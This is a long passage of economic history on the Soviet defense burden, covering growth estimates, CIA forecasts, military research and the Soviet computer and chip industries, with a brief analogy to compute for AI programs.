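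Harrison thinks the distinction between income levels and growth rates may explain these weak results. A country that has carried a steady burden for thirty years may be much poorer than it would have been, yet still grow at a normal rate, so a comparison of growth rates would miss the whole cost.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Military spending can look beneficial because fast-growing countries can afford to expand their armies, or harmful because a country at war may grow slowly as a result of the war. Most of these studies concern market economies, where a firm that loses workers or steel to the military can bid for replacements. That makes them a poor guide to the Soviet economy, where officials decided who received supplies.

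### When extra machines do little without extra workers

The loss can be larger, and the squeeze on households tighter, if capital is a poor substitute for labor. If a workshop with ten lathes and ten operators buys ten more lathes that each need an operator, output hardly rises unless it also hires ten more people. If the new lathes are automatic, the same ten workers can run all twenty.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in capital per worker that goes with a 1 percent change in the value of an extra worker relative to an extra machine. An elasticity of zero means capital and labor are useful only in fixed proportions. The calculations above use an elasticity of 1, the usual assumption, which gives a Cobb-Douglas production function.

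Published estimates for the Soviet economy range from about 0.37 to 0.75. The table shows how much the difference matters in an economy with an initial capital share of one third.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output when capital per worker doubles | Fall in the return on an extra unit of capital | Long-run loss when investment falls from 30 to 25 percent of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 37% | 8.7% |
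| 0.75 | 24% | 47% | 9.1% |
| 0.37 | 17% | 77% | 11.1% |

From the same starting point, losing investment does more damage when workers cannot easily make up for a shortage of machines.

Harrison uses another effect of difficult substitution to explain how a constant defense burden might become harder to bear over time. If each new machine adds less to output than the one before, capital grows faster than output. The state then has to invest a rising share of output just to keep the capital stock growing at the same rate.

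If capital has to grow by 6 percent a year and 4 percent of it wears out each year, annual investment must equal 10 percent of the capital stock.

| Capital stock as a multiple of annual output | Investment needed | Defense | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 3 | 30% | 15% | 55% |
| 4 | 40% | 15% | 45% |

The military's share stays constant, but the remainder it competes for shrinks. This is the best theoretical reason to think a constant burden could contribute to a growing problem.

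The same argument weakens the case that the Soviet Union could have escaped the problem by investing its military budget. Once the country had a great deal of capital per worker, more would have added little. If the economy with an elasticity of 0.37 doubles its capital per worker and stays at that level, cutting investment by a sixth then lowers long-run output by only about 3 percent, compared with 11 percent before the doubling. When capital substitutes poorly for labor, the burden is harder on households if the leadership insists on using investment to raise growth. But a leadership short of workers also loses less growth when it spends on missiles instead of machine tools.

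### Easterly and Fischer's test

Easterly and Fischer tested several of these explanations together in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995). They used both Soviet and Western estimates because the official Soviet statistics showed faster growth than the Western ones. The World Bank's *Soviet Economic Decline Dataset* contains their annual figures for the Soviet Union from 1928 to 1987 and for its republics from 1970 to 1990.

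A comparison with other countries, allowing for initial income, education, population growth and investment, predicted that the Soviet economy would grow by nearly 5 percent a year between 1960 and 1989. It grew by about 2.4 percent. After allowing for investment and education, its growth performance was the worst in the world, and it deteriorated over time.

This comparison holds investment constant, so the shortfall cannot be explained by the military taking money from investment. The Soviet Union invested heavily and got little growth for it. If the military caused the shortfall, it must have done so by making civilian investment less productive.

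#### The estimate for defense

Easterly and Fischer examined military spending in a separate regression based on the economist Daniel Landau's work. Harrison reports that they confirmed Landau's result, an upside-down U in which more military spending goes with faster growth at low levels of spending and slower growth at higher levels.

The Soviet burden was far out on the downward side of any such curve, where evidence is thin because few countries have spent 15 percent of output on their militaries for long. An estimate for the Soviet Union therefore depends heavily on the shape researchers choose for the curve. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, describes the result as "not very significant".

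Easterly and Fischer concluded that there was "some evidence" that defense "modestly contributed to the Soviet debacle", and an earlier version of their paper called the evidence "tentative". According to Simon, they did not think excessive military spending could plausibly explain why the Soviet result was so extreme. Their work therefore supports the claim that the burden did some harm to growth, but not that it was the main cause of stagnation.

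#### The production function and Beare's correction

Their preferred explanation was that capital substituted poorly for labor. They estimated a production function, an equation that relates output to capital, labor and technical progress. With the CIA's figures, the estimated elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was 0.37, and the rate of technical progress appeared almost constant, at about 1.1 percent a year in every decade.

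Easterly and Fischer also pointed out that Japan and South Korea had increased their capital relative to output as much as the Soviet Union had. Economists had often blamed the Soviet slowdown on this "extensive" growth, in which a country adds more inputs instead of using them better. Since Japan and South Korea had done the same and prospered, Easterly and Fischer argued that Soviet capital must have run into diminishing returns much sooner.

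Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a simple error in this part of their work. The equation let the rate of technical progress differ by decade, but in a way that made the level of technology jump at the start of each new decade.

Suppose technology improves by 3 percent a year for ten years and then by 1 percent. Ignoring compounding, it should be 30 percent above its starting level after ten years and 31 percent after eleven. If the equation instead multiplies the new rate by all the years since the start, technology in year eleven is only 11 percent above its starting level. Output did not collapse at the start of each decade, so the equation could fit the data only if every decade had nearly the same rate. The apparently constant rate of technical progress was largely a product of the mistake.

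Saul sets out the results before and after the correction.

| | Original estimate | Beare's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Technical progress, 1950–59 | 1.09% a year | 2.90% a year |
| Technical progress, 1960–69 | 1.10% | 1.35% |
| Technical progress, 1970–79 | 1.16% | 0.61% |
| Technical progress, 1980–87 | 1.09% | −0.14% |

In the corrected figures, capital and labor now substitute for each other fairly well, but technical progress slows in every decade until it disappears. Beare did not, however, claim to have found the true elasticity of substitution. In Simon's summary, Beare argued that the margins of error were so large, and the sets of Soviet data so inconsistent, that the elasticity could have been almost anything.

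In *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the criticism as "both valid and helpful". They then estimated a modified equation that let the rate of technical progress change smoothly over time. It also showed a strong decline in technical progress, but the elasticity was still low, and they maintained that the low elasticity had doomed the Soviet strategy of growth through investment.

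Saul later kept the original form of the equation but used output and labor figures from the Conference Board, an American business research group, and the CIA's figures for capital. This change of data alone nearly doubled the elasticity, to 0.69. Saul also warns that the results can depend on the units of the data, and that errors in one year tend to carry over into the next, which makes estimates look more precise than they are.

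The exchange supports the decline in productivity better than it supports the low elasticity. Both sides found the decline once they removed the error, but they disagreed about the elasticity despite using much the same numbers.

#### Whether the correction changes the result for defense

Beare's correction does not change the estimate for defense, because the error was in the production function, which used Soviet data over time. The regression on military spending compared countries, and its result is still as weak as it was in 1995.

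But the corrected figures do show a large productivity slowdown, which the defense burden might help explain. There would have been no slowdown if technical progress had been constant, as Easterly and Fischer first thought. The military could have contributed to the slowdown by drawing engineers away from civilian industry or by leaving civilian factories short of good materials.

The timing still fits that explanation poorly. Technical progress fell from nearly 3 percent a year to nothing, while the military's share of output stayed the same after 1960, so a constant burden would have had to become much more harmful over time. An economy may need its best engineers more once it runs out of foreign machines to copy and spare workers to move into factories, but none of these regressions tests that idea.

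### What the CIA expected from cuts in defense

The CIA's economists estimated what would happen if the Soviet leadership moved resources out of the military. In an early estimate, from 1957, they told Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's adviser on arms control, that recent Soviet disarmament proposals could release 2.5 million men from the armed forces. They also estimated that weapons purchases would be 11 or 42 percent lower than the agency was then projecting, depending on the scenario. They thought the freed labor and factory capacity could significantly increase civilian production.

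In August 1966 they examined an American arms control plan that would have reduced Soviet military spending by 13 percent between 1965 and 1970. Noren reports that they expected only a small effect on economic growth, with larger benefits for consumers. This is what the standard theory predicts. With defense at about 15 percent of GNP, a 13 percent cut frees about 2 percent of GNP. Households can consume that immediately, but if it is invested, it takes years to raise output and raises it by less than many people expect.

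A CIA paper of March 1970, *Investment and Growth in the USSR*, was more pessimistic. It fitted an equation in which returns to capital could fall as capital per worker rose, a possibility Easterly and Fischer examined 25 years later. It found that returns to new investment were "strongly diminishing", so more investment would not guarantee even the current rate of growth. Other economists inside and outside the agency disagreed about the equation, and the CIA went back to the Cobb-Douglas form for its forecasts.

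By 1979 the agency had a computer model of the whole Soviet economy, called SOVSIM. It divided the economy into fifteen sectors, each with its own production function, and used Soviet input-output tables to limit how far one sector could grow without supplies from the others. Its baseline forecast was growth of 2.5 percent a year from 1981 to 1985. When analysts varied the assumptions about the leadership's policies or the outlook for oil and exports, the forecast hardly changed.

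Two later forecasts came close to testing the effect of military spending. In 1982 the CIA assumed that the military budget would grow by 4.5 percent a year, and forecast GNP growth of less than 2 percent for the 1980s, with consumption per person falling after 1985. By early 1984, when analysts ran the model again, they had learned that military spending was growing much more slowly than they had thought, and they had become more optimistic about energy supplies. Even with both changes, the forecast for GNP growth rose only to about 2 percent. Slower growth in military spending must have accounted for only part of this small gain.

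These results agree with Greenslade's view that moving military money into investment would do little for growth. They are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most come from related models at one agency. In a model that calculates output from the quantity of labor and capital, a modest shift in investment has a modest effect. Such a model can't capture any effect of civilian managers getting good steel on time or keeping their best designers. The analysts thought the underlying problem was that the economy was using its labor and capital less and less efficiently, and that only fundamental reform would change this.

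Noren judges the CIA's medium- and long-term predictions of Soviet growth "remarkably accurate" when compared with the agency's own later estimates. In December 1954 it projected annual growth of either 4.2 or 5.2 percent from 1953 to 1975, depending on how much the state invested. It later estimated the actual rate at 5.1 percent.

The damage from defense spending was probably more concentrated than the totals imply. In 1985 the CIA estimated that weapons purchases were no more than 7 percent of GNP but took over a quarter of all machinery output. The military drew especially heavily on high-quality metals, precision machine tools and electronic parts, which civilian industry needed to modernize. Cutting purchases would have released the kinds of goods that investment required, although a plant that made missile guidance systems could not quickly start making looms.

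The agency also warned that the burden might rise. Soviet plans for new weapons could increase military spending by as much as 4 percent a year for a decade, while the economy might grow by only 2 percent a year. At those rates, a burden of 14 percent would reach 17 percent after ten years. The increase would have to come from household consumption or from the new investment that Gorbachev wanted for industry, food and energy.

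### How long other countries carried heavy burdens

Harrison also discusses a type of arms-race model, proposed by the economist Murray Wolfson, in which the difference between those two growth rates is central. A state in this model needs at least enough investment to replace worn-out capital, enough consumption to keep its people loyal and working, and enough military force to deter its rival. If the rival's economy grows faster, the cost of deterrence rises faster than the state's output. With the rival growing by 3 percent a year and the state by 2 percent, a burden of 15 percent becomes about 18 percent after twenty years. Eventually the three needs add up to more than the economy can produce.

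The Soviet burden did not rise in this way after 1960. Harrison also doubts that the minimums are ever so definite. Between 1941 and 1944, Germany tripled its arms production under heavy bombing and still built factories faster than the bombing destroyed them. People put up with shortages they would once have considered intolerable. Peacetime burdens in other countries also suggest there is no fixed percentage at which an economy fails, though what made each burden bearable varied greatly.

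Israel carried a heavier burden than the Soviet Union for about a decade. After the war of October 1973, its military spending reached around 30 percent of GDP and was still about a fifth in the early 1980s. Economic growth dropped to roughly 3 percent a year, from close to 10 percent for much of the period before the war. By 1984 inflation was above 400 percent. In July 1985 the government introduced an emergency stabilization plan that included cuts in public spending, and the burden fell below 10 percent of GDP during the 1990s.

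Military spending was not necessarily what slowed Israel's economy, since oil prices also rose steeply in 1973 and growth slowed in most rich countries. Israel also had help that the Soviet Union lacked, because the United States paid for many of its imported weapons. These count as Israeli military spending but did not use up Israeli output. The Israeli case shows that a market economy with a wealthy ally can sustain a military burden of 20 to 30 percent for about ten years, and that growth can recover after the government reduces it.

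North Korea has kept up a heavy defense burden for much longer. Its government says defense takes about 16 percent of the state budget, a figure no more trustworthy than the old Soviet one. The US State Department's estimates of its military spending for the decade to the mid-2010s range from about an eighth to nearly a quarter of GDP. The range is wide because nobody outside the country knows its GDP or what its army pays for supplies.

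Soviet aid to North Korea ended around 1991, and a famine in the mid-1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The state still kept its large army, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. A government that can prevent its people from protesting or leaving can evidently spend a very large share of its output on the military for decades, even when output collapses. North Korea's record is evidence about political endurance more than economic health, since few other governments would survive such poverty.

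Russia's burden since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 has been much lighter. SIPRI put Russian military spending at 7.1 percent of GDP in 2024, about twice the share before the invasion. The federal budget adopted for 2026 set aside 12.9 trillion rubles for national defense, about 5.5 percent of expected GDP. That budget line covers less spending than SIPRI's definition, so the two percentages alone do not show a decline.

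The Russian economy grew by more than 4 percent in both 2023 and 2024, as arms factories hired workers and the state paid large bonuses to volunteers. Growth then fell to about 1 percent in 2025. Because unemployment was very low, more military demand mainly pushed up wages and prices. The central bank had already raised its interest rate to 21 percent in October 2024. Higher military spending can raise growth for a year or two while there are idle workers and plants, but this does not show that it improves growth in the long run.

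Russia has had this defense burden for less than five years, and the burden is at most about half the Soviet share. Russia also pays most of its new soldiers well above civilian wages, whereas the Soviet Union relied on poorly paid conscripts. Russia's experience so far is better evidence of the cost of increasing military spending quickly than of the cost of keeping it high for thirty years.

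## Scientists, computers and chips under military priority

The Soviet military took much of the country's research staff and, around 1970, nearly all of its microchips. The defense share of GNP does not show this, because the same 15 percent spent mostly on conscripts and their food would have left civilian industry with its engineers.

### How much of Soviet research was military

The usual figure is that defense took three-quarters of all Soviet research and development. Greenslade listed it around 1970 among statements then circulating about the defense burden, but he did not derive it. The CIA had been relying on the published science budget for research spending, so the figure was probably a judgment about defense's share of that budget, not a count of scientists.

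Estimates of the number of researchers are no more reliable. Ednan Agaev, who headed the Soviet Foreign Ministry's work on converting arms factories to civilian use, thought that 85 to 90 percent of researchers in the Moscow area worked for the military, but his ministry had been unable to get the real figures. culture-of-peace.info's *Economic Collapse of Soviet Union* quotes him but is a weak source. It considers his estimate too high and cites another, that half of the area's applied research was for defense. Both estimates cover only the Moscow area, though Moscow had over 40 percent of the country's research organizations.

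Spending figures provide a rough check on the military's share of all research spending. By the official accounts, military research cost about 1.5 percent of GNP in 1989. If it was instead a fifth of a 15 percent defense burden, as the CIA believed, it cost 3 percent. If the military's share was one-half, total research came to 3 percent of GNP on the official figure and 6 percent on the CIA's. If the share was three-quarters, the totals were 2 and 4 percent. The United States was spending less than 3 percent at the time, so three-quarters is believable with either figure, while one-half is hard to reconcile with the CIA's. Research was certainly a larger part of defense spending in the Soviet Union than in the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the Soviet share at 24 percent at the end of the 1980s, compared with 13.4 percent in the United States.

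The military's share of equipment varied greatly by product. In its 1975 study, the CIA estimated that in 1970 defense took 35 percent of numerically controlled machine tools, half of communications equipment, 60 percent of electronics and about 90 percent of integrated circuits (chips). It put the share of all machinery at about 30 percent in 1960 and 20 percent in 1973. That decline may have been smaller than estimated, because these figures predate the repricing of 1976 and by 1985 the agency thought weapons took more than a quarter of machinery output.

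A high military share can also mean that civilians were buying very little. The CIA attributed part of the gap between the Soviet and American machinery shares to low Soviet production of cars and household appliances. The same probably applies to chips in 1970, when few civilian products used them. Trains and trucks are better evidence of direct competition between military and civilian production. The CIA noticed that as tank production rose over about a decade, output of railcars and locomotives fell.

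The military also increased the supply of scientists. Between 1950 and 1972, the number of Soviet scientists and engineers with graduate degrees rose from 54,000 to 298,000. According to the 1975 study, the state probably would not have trained so many without the arms race. In its view, defense still had the "lion's share" of the best people, but its advantage over civilian industry was shrinking as more graduates became available.

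### Whether losing researchers slowed civilian industry

The economic historian Robert Allen argued that it did, but in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (2001) he did not think the money alone could have mattered much. He used CIA estimates in which the defense burden rose from 12 percent of GDP in the late 1960s to 16 percent in the early 1980s, a steeper rise than in the agency's final series. Even if the state had invested the whole increase, the investment rate would have risen only from 36 to 40 percent.

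Allen argued that advanced weapons needed many researchers, so the defense ministries took most of the new technical staff. In his account, civilian machine builders then designed fewer new machines, and the factories that bought from them had less new technology to install. He relied on two specialists in Soviet technology, Vladimir Kontorovich and Robert Campbell. Kontorovich found that the number of new prototypes brought into use each year fell from the 1960s to 1985, and that almost all of the decline was in civilian prototypes. Campbell found that in the decade before 1985 the defense ministries absorbed most of the growth in research staff and also outcompeted the civilian ministries for investment.

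The gas industry shows how this worked in practice. It was a top civilian priority, and its expansion required six new pipelines and 21,000 kilometers of very wide pipe. The Soviet Union imported almost all of the pipe because building mills to make it would have taken too long. The pipelines needed hundreds of compressors to push the gas to Europe. The Nevskii plant built a satisfactory 10-megawatt compressor but never a reliable 25-megawatt one. The best large Soviet model used a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry.

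Allen also calculated how much of the slowdown the arms race could explain. Total factor productivity, or output per unit of labor and capital combined, grew by 1.5 percent a year in the 1960s and fell by 0.5 percent a year in the early 1980s. GNP growth dropped from 5.2 to 2.0 percent. Restoring the two lost points of productivity growth would have raised GNP growth to 4 percent, reversing more than half of the decline. In a summary of his book *Farm to Factory*, Allen calls the whole productivity decline an upper bound on the damage from the arms race.

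The true figure was probably well below that bound, because Allen also had another explanation for the decline. In the 1960s planners began rebuilding old factories instead of constructing new ones, and they moved mining and drilling to Siberia as the older deposits ran out. Both policies used a lot of investment but added little output. Between 1975 and 1985 the steel industry's capital grew by 55 percent and its workforce by 9 percent, but output rose by only 10 percent. Productivity fell by 12 percent in steel, 21 percent in oil and 24 percent in coal, far more than in industry as a whole. A shortage of machine designers could have made these losses worse, but exhausted mines and poorly chosen projects are the more obvious causes. *Farm to Factory* (2003) blames both the military and wasteful investment for the stagnation after 1970.

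#### Greenslade's objection

Greenslade answered an earlier version of this argument three decades before Allen. He expected shortages of specialized materials and equipment, like those of the early 1960s, to ease with time, yet productivity growth kept slowing even as civilian research expanded. He concluded that the problem was institutional, and that civilian industry could not have used many more researchers well without drastic reform.

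Civilian managers had good reasons to avoid new technology. Their bonuses depended on meeting output targets, and changing to a new product or process interrupted production. Separate institutes did most of the research, often without consulting the factories that were supposed to use the results. Glavneftemash, which made two-thirds of the country's oil-field equipment, used its own research facilities for current production to meet demand for drilling rigs. Extra researchers there might also have been assigned to production.

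Allen answered the institutional explanation with a point from Easterly and Fischer: Soviet research institutions had not changed around 1970, so they could not explain a sudden fall in productivity. This objection is serious but not decisive, because the same institutions may have mattered less while the country was building new factories and staffing them with spare workers, and more once growth depended on improving existing factories.

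Greenslade's expectation that shortages would ease also depends on military demand no longer growing. If the military took most of the new researchers every year, as Campbell found, civilian industry would have stayed short of them. This fits CIA estimates that military research spending kept growing after arms purchases levelled off in 1975. So the diversion of researchers probably slowed civilian technology, but returning them to civilian work would have repaired only part of the damage.

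Ofer (1980), in *The Relative Efficiency of Military Research and Development in the Soviet Union*, doubted that the military laboratories were as productive as they seemed. Research was relatively expensive in a command economy, so it made sense for the Soviet military to use less of it than the American military did. Dividing military results by a small research effort makes each researcher look very productive, even if much of the result came from elsewhere. Ofer also thought that the military's priority did serious harm to civilian research, which this calculation leaves out.

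### From original computers to copies of IBM's

Computing is the closest Soviet counterpart to a program for building the chips and data centers that AI requires. The Soviet Union started well. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979) describes the MESM, which began operating in 1951, as the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe. Britain had built the first such machine in 1949. By 1953 the Soviet Union had also built the BESM-1, a large scientific computer, and that year it became the third country to produce a computer in series.

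In both countries these early computers were for scientific and engineering calculations. American companies then found a much bigger market in payrolls, accounts and stock records. They already had staff selling and repairing office machines for the same customers. The Soviet Union had no such office-machine industry, and its leaders saw little need for one. By 1961 its engineers had developed almost two dozen models of digital computer, but its factories had made only a few hundred units in total.

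According to Goodman, the Soviet military could have had better transistor computers before 1964 if it had wanted them badly enough, and it must have decided not to pay for them. Even the space program, one of the country's most prestigious projects, made do with very little computing. Some of the later lag therefore came from a choice about priorities rather than a failed attempt to keep up.

The BESM-6, in production from 1965, was the best of the original Soviet designs. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in series production. But its memory was slow and small, and it lacked reliable disks, printers and other peripherals. Customers had to repair their machines and write most of their own programs. Many altered the hardware so much that they could not share software with other owners of the same model.

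Soviet planners wanted a compatible family of computers, in which a program written for a small machine would also run on a larger one. Their first attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and unsuited to office work. IBM released its own compatible family, System/360, at about the same time and sold it in very large numbers.

The decision to copy System/360 was made in several steps, so its date is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences leaked the plan about ten years earlier. According to computer-museum.ru, an online museum of Russian computing, the institute of Sergei Lebedev, designer of the MESM, discussed the merits of IBM's series in a 1966 report on a new line of computers. The CIA dates the public announcement to 1967 and the apparent final choice of IBM's design to 1969, when five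 East European countries joined the project. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, also place the change of policy in the second half of the 1960s.

The main attraction of IBM's System/360 design was its software. IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of person-years writing programs for it. These programs were easy to obtain, and a machine that used the same instructions could run them. East Germany, which was already copying IBM machines, argued for the design, while others in the bloc preferred one of their own.

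Engineers built the resulting computers, called Ryad ("series"), from their own components but reproduced IBM's instructions and the connections between major units. The project involved 70 to 80 organizations and several hundred thousand people. Goodman judged that it took as long as IBM's original development and produced less reliable machines. They were still a great improvement for Soviet users, who for the first time could generally get disk storage and printers that handled the Russian alphabet. By the end of the 1970s several thousand were in operation, and the Soviet Union was making more computers than it could properly maintain.

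The American lead in computers was already overwhelming by the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union was making its own designs in tiny numbers. The later decision to copy IBM did not create the Soviet lag, but it ensured that Soviet engineers would follow, since they could not begin until IBM had produced a design to copy.

### Chips and Western equipment

Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow, was the center of the Soviet chip industry. Asia Times traces it to a proposal by Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, American engineers who had fled just before the arrest of the spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Khrushchev adopted their plan, hoping to catch up with the United States in electronics. Barr later designed the first digital computers for Soviet nuclear submarines.

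American companies were selling large computers with integrated circuits by late 1965. A small Soviet computer, the Nairi-3, used integrated circuits in 1968 or 1969, but no medium-sized Soviet computer used them successfully until 1972 or 1973. The Soviet industry then improved quickly, using a lot of foreign equipment.

Western governments restricted the sale of such equipment to the Soviet bloc, and Soviet trade officials and intelligence officers organized ways to evade them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reported that more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment reached the Soviet Union from the early 1970s to the early 1980s. Some of it was not under export control. In one year in the early 1970s, the illegal purchases included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces and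 10 devices for aligning the patterns that form a circuit. More than 300 firms in over 30 countries took part in this trade.

The Soviet Union also bought materials and finished chips from abroad. Before 1980 it legally imported hundreds of tons of the very pure silicon that chips require, and it bought through intermediaries after the West restricted sales. It may have illegally imported as many as 100 million integrated circuits a year.

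A separate program under the Military-Industrial Commission collected documents and single samples for weapons designers to study. Its annual fund of about half a billion rubles equaled about 0.5 percent of the CIA's estimate of Soviet defense spending in 1980. In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and its collectors filled about a third of them.

According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the imported equipment was largely responsible for cutting the Soviet lag in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985. The office was arguing for stricter controls, so it had reason to stress what the West had supplied. Its estimate of the remaining lag is more credible, because CIA analysts reached the same figure for microprocessors (chips that hold a computer's central processor) by comparing when equivalent products first appeared.

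CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gives these lags behind the United States.

| Technology | Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Ryad mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |

The Soviet Union also had no supercomputer, nine years after the first American commercial model appeared. The analysts expected it to fall further behind during the 1980s. Copying Western microprocessors could only partly close the gap, because a team needed one to four years to take one apart and reproduce its design, and starting production took longer still.

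Dates of first delivery make the Soviet position look better than it was, because the date is the same whether a country built one working machine or ten thousand. The CIA would have added about four years to the lag in mainframes to account for quality, quantity and cost. The production numbers from Goodman and the CIA show why.

| Type of machine | Soviet production | Western production |
|---|---|---|
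| Early general-purpose computers | M-20 and M-220: perhaps 3,000 in about 15 years | IBM 1400 series: over 14,000 in 1960–63 |
| Compatible families | Ural-10: probably no more than 1,000 in 1965–72 | IBM System/360: over 35,000 by 1970 |
| Minicomputers | SM series: 1,000 a year planned for 1982 | PDP-11: almost 100,000 installed by the end of 1981 |
| Microprocessors in 1983 | roughly 60,000 to 600,000 | over 60 million |
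| Largest scientific computers | Elbrus: 5–10 a year from 1979 | Cray: about 7 a year in 1976–84 |

The microprocessor estimate is the least certain. The CIA had only fragmentary information and suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of the Western total.

For a compute program, making too few chips matters more than making outdated ones. If chips double in power every two years, one that is five years behind is about a sixth as powerful as the newest. A country that makes such chips, and only a hundredth as many as the leader, adds less than a five-hundredth as much computing power each year.

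### Why priority worked better for missiles than for chips

In the production table, the Soviet Union matched Western output only in the largest scientific computers. A state can build five or ten large machines a year by giving one institute the best parts and people. The Elbrus was still much slower than a Cray, and most of the Elbrus machines the CIA heard about had a single processor, although the design allowed up to ten. The CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had enough computers for important projects that needed only a few, but that all other users would face shortages and delays.

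Missiles and nuclear weapons were projects of this kind. The Soviet Union bought about 140 intercontinental missiles a year between 1976 and 1983. With numbers that small, the military's inspectors and its first claim on scarce materials could make up for many of the economy's weaknesses. The buyers knew exactly what they wanted and could measure the results against American weapons. They also cared much less about price than a civilian customer would.

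Soviet missile designers could even work around bad electronics by using extra computers. Soviet intercontinental missiles each carried three guidance computers, while the American Minuteman carried one. Individual Soviet computers failed in flight tests, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because the whole computer system did. A country can afford to triple the computers on a few hundred missiles, but it cannot equip its factories and offices that way.

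Errors do much more damage in chip-making because each chip goes through a long series of delicate steps, and an error in any of them can ruin it. The share of chips that work is called the yield. If there are 100 steps and each goes right 99 percent of the time, the yield is 37 percent. At 98 percent, the yield falls to 13 percent and each working chip costs nearly three times as much. A missile program can pay that price for a few thousand chips, but computers built from such chips cannot be cheap.

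Manufacturers raise yields mainly by making many chips. American companies told the CIA that high volume quickly exposed the steps causing rejects. Soviet plants made few chips, so they learned slowly, and their low yields kept chips scarce and expensive. Designers often had to spread a processor over several simple chips because the plants had trouble making a complex one. The military took most of the output and accepted the cost, but volume and yields stayed low.

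Chip-making also depends on many suppliers, and one poor material can ruin the output of an excellent factory. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an older kind of computer memory that suited military equipment. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of its capacity. The Japanese equipment worked, but the Soviet metals used in it were too poor. Officials could have supplied one plant with better metal by taking it from another, but a whole electronics industry would have needed better metals, chemicals and instruments at all its plants at once.

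American computer makers had to please millions of office workers and small businesses, and many of their improvements began with customers' complaints. A Soviet computer factory's most important target was usually the number of processors it made, while printers and disks counted for less and customer repairs for even less. The factories that were supposed to use the computers had little reason to want them, since installing one could disrupt production. Secrecy also kept engineers from learning what others had already done.

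Priority did not guarantee success, even in projects that built only a few units. Around 1970 Greenslade pointed to the relative failure of the Soviet space program and suggested that the armed forces had treated space as a secondary goal. The United States had set up a new civilian agency for space. Some military technologies also succeeded in long production runs. The Soviet Union built thousands of good tanks, using skills that its heavy industry already had, and the designs changed slowly enough for the factories to master them.

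A large AI program would have more in common with the chip industry than with the missile program, because it needs huge numbers of nearly identical advanced chips, and a few excellent machines cannot replace them. The Soviet record is therefore a warning against relying on military priority alone to obtain compute, though it applies less to a country that can buy chips abroad or already has a large civilian electronics industry.

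In the late 1980s the Soviet leadership tried to extend priority to civilian technology. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies*, which uses information up to August 1987, reports that Gorbachev had chosen microelectronics, computers, telecommunications and automated machine tools to lead the economic revival. He urged scientists and managers to produce more of them and move them into factories faster.

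## What officials' papers and the timing of events show about the collapse

Gorbachev's drive to modernize civilian industry failed, and in 1990 the Soviet economy began to collapse. *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (Harrison 2002) reports that real incomes fell by a third in four years, after nearly half a century of growth with few interruptions. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991.

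The Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Hawaii, describes a popular explanation for the Soviet collapse, in which the United States used its stronger economy to draw the Soviet Union into an arms race it could not afford. In this account, President Reagan's plan for a missile defense system was the final strain that brought the Soviet Union down. If this is right, a command economy could not bear a defense burden of 15 percent of GNP for long.

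### The case that the arms race broke the economy

Wolfson's arms-race model, which Harrison adapts, gives this explanation a mechanism. Suppose a state produces 100 units and needs at least 30 for investment, 50 for consumption and 15 for defense, which leaves 5 to spare. The first two needs grow with output, because there is more capital to replace and a more skilled workforce expects better pay. The rival's military budget determines how much the state must spend on defense. If that budget grows one percentage point a year faster than the state's output, the 5 spare units are gone in about thirty years. A sudden increase of a third in the rival's budget would use them up immediately.

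The state must then underfund investment, consumption or defense. If it invests too little, capacity shrinks, leaving even less to divide the next year. If it cuts consumption too far, people stop working hard or turn against the regime. If it cuts defense, it can no longer deter an attack.

The early 1980s looked a lot like this model. When Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy had been growing about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one for a decade, and Reagan was rapidly expanding the American military. A year later Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Americans were counting on Soviet fear of missile defense and wanted "to exhaust us" (quoted by the historian Sarah Paine on the Dwarkesh Podcast). In October 1986 he warned his colleagues that they would lose another round of the arms race "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities."

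In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) use that warning to argue that economic strain drove the Soviet retreat. They put defense spending at 15 to 20 percent of GDP in the early 1980s, and rising. The Soviet Union was also paying for an empire. Foreign aid alone took about 2 percent of GDP, and the East European allies received Soviet energy and raw materials in exchange for goods that would have sold poorly elsewhere.

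The technological gap was also growing. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers, while American factories made nearly 8.7 million. Some generals wanted a crash program in microelectronics, like the earlier one for nuclear weapons. But the country had last made such an effort in the 1950s, when the economy was growing fast.

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that these pressures explain the Soviet retreat from the Cold War better than the new ideas of Gorbachev and his advisers. Their best evidence is that the retreat began under much more conventional leaders. In 1980–81 Brezhnev and his colleagues privately ruled out sending troops into Poland because it was beyond Soviet means, and in 1982 Brezhnev lectured his commanders on controlling costs. English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that Brooks and Wohlforth had given too much weight to material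 causes and too little to the "new thinkers".

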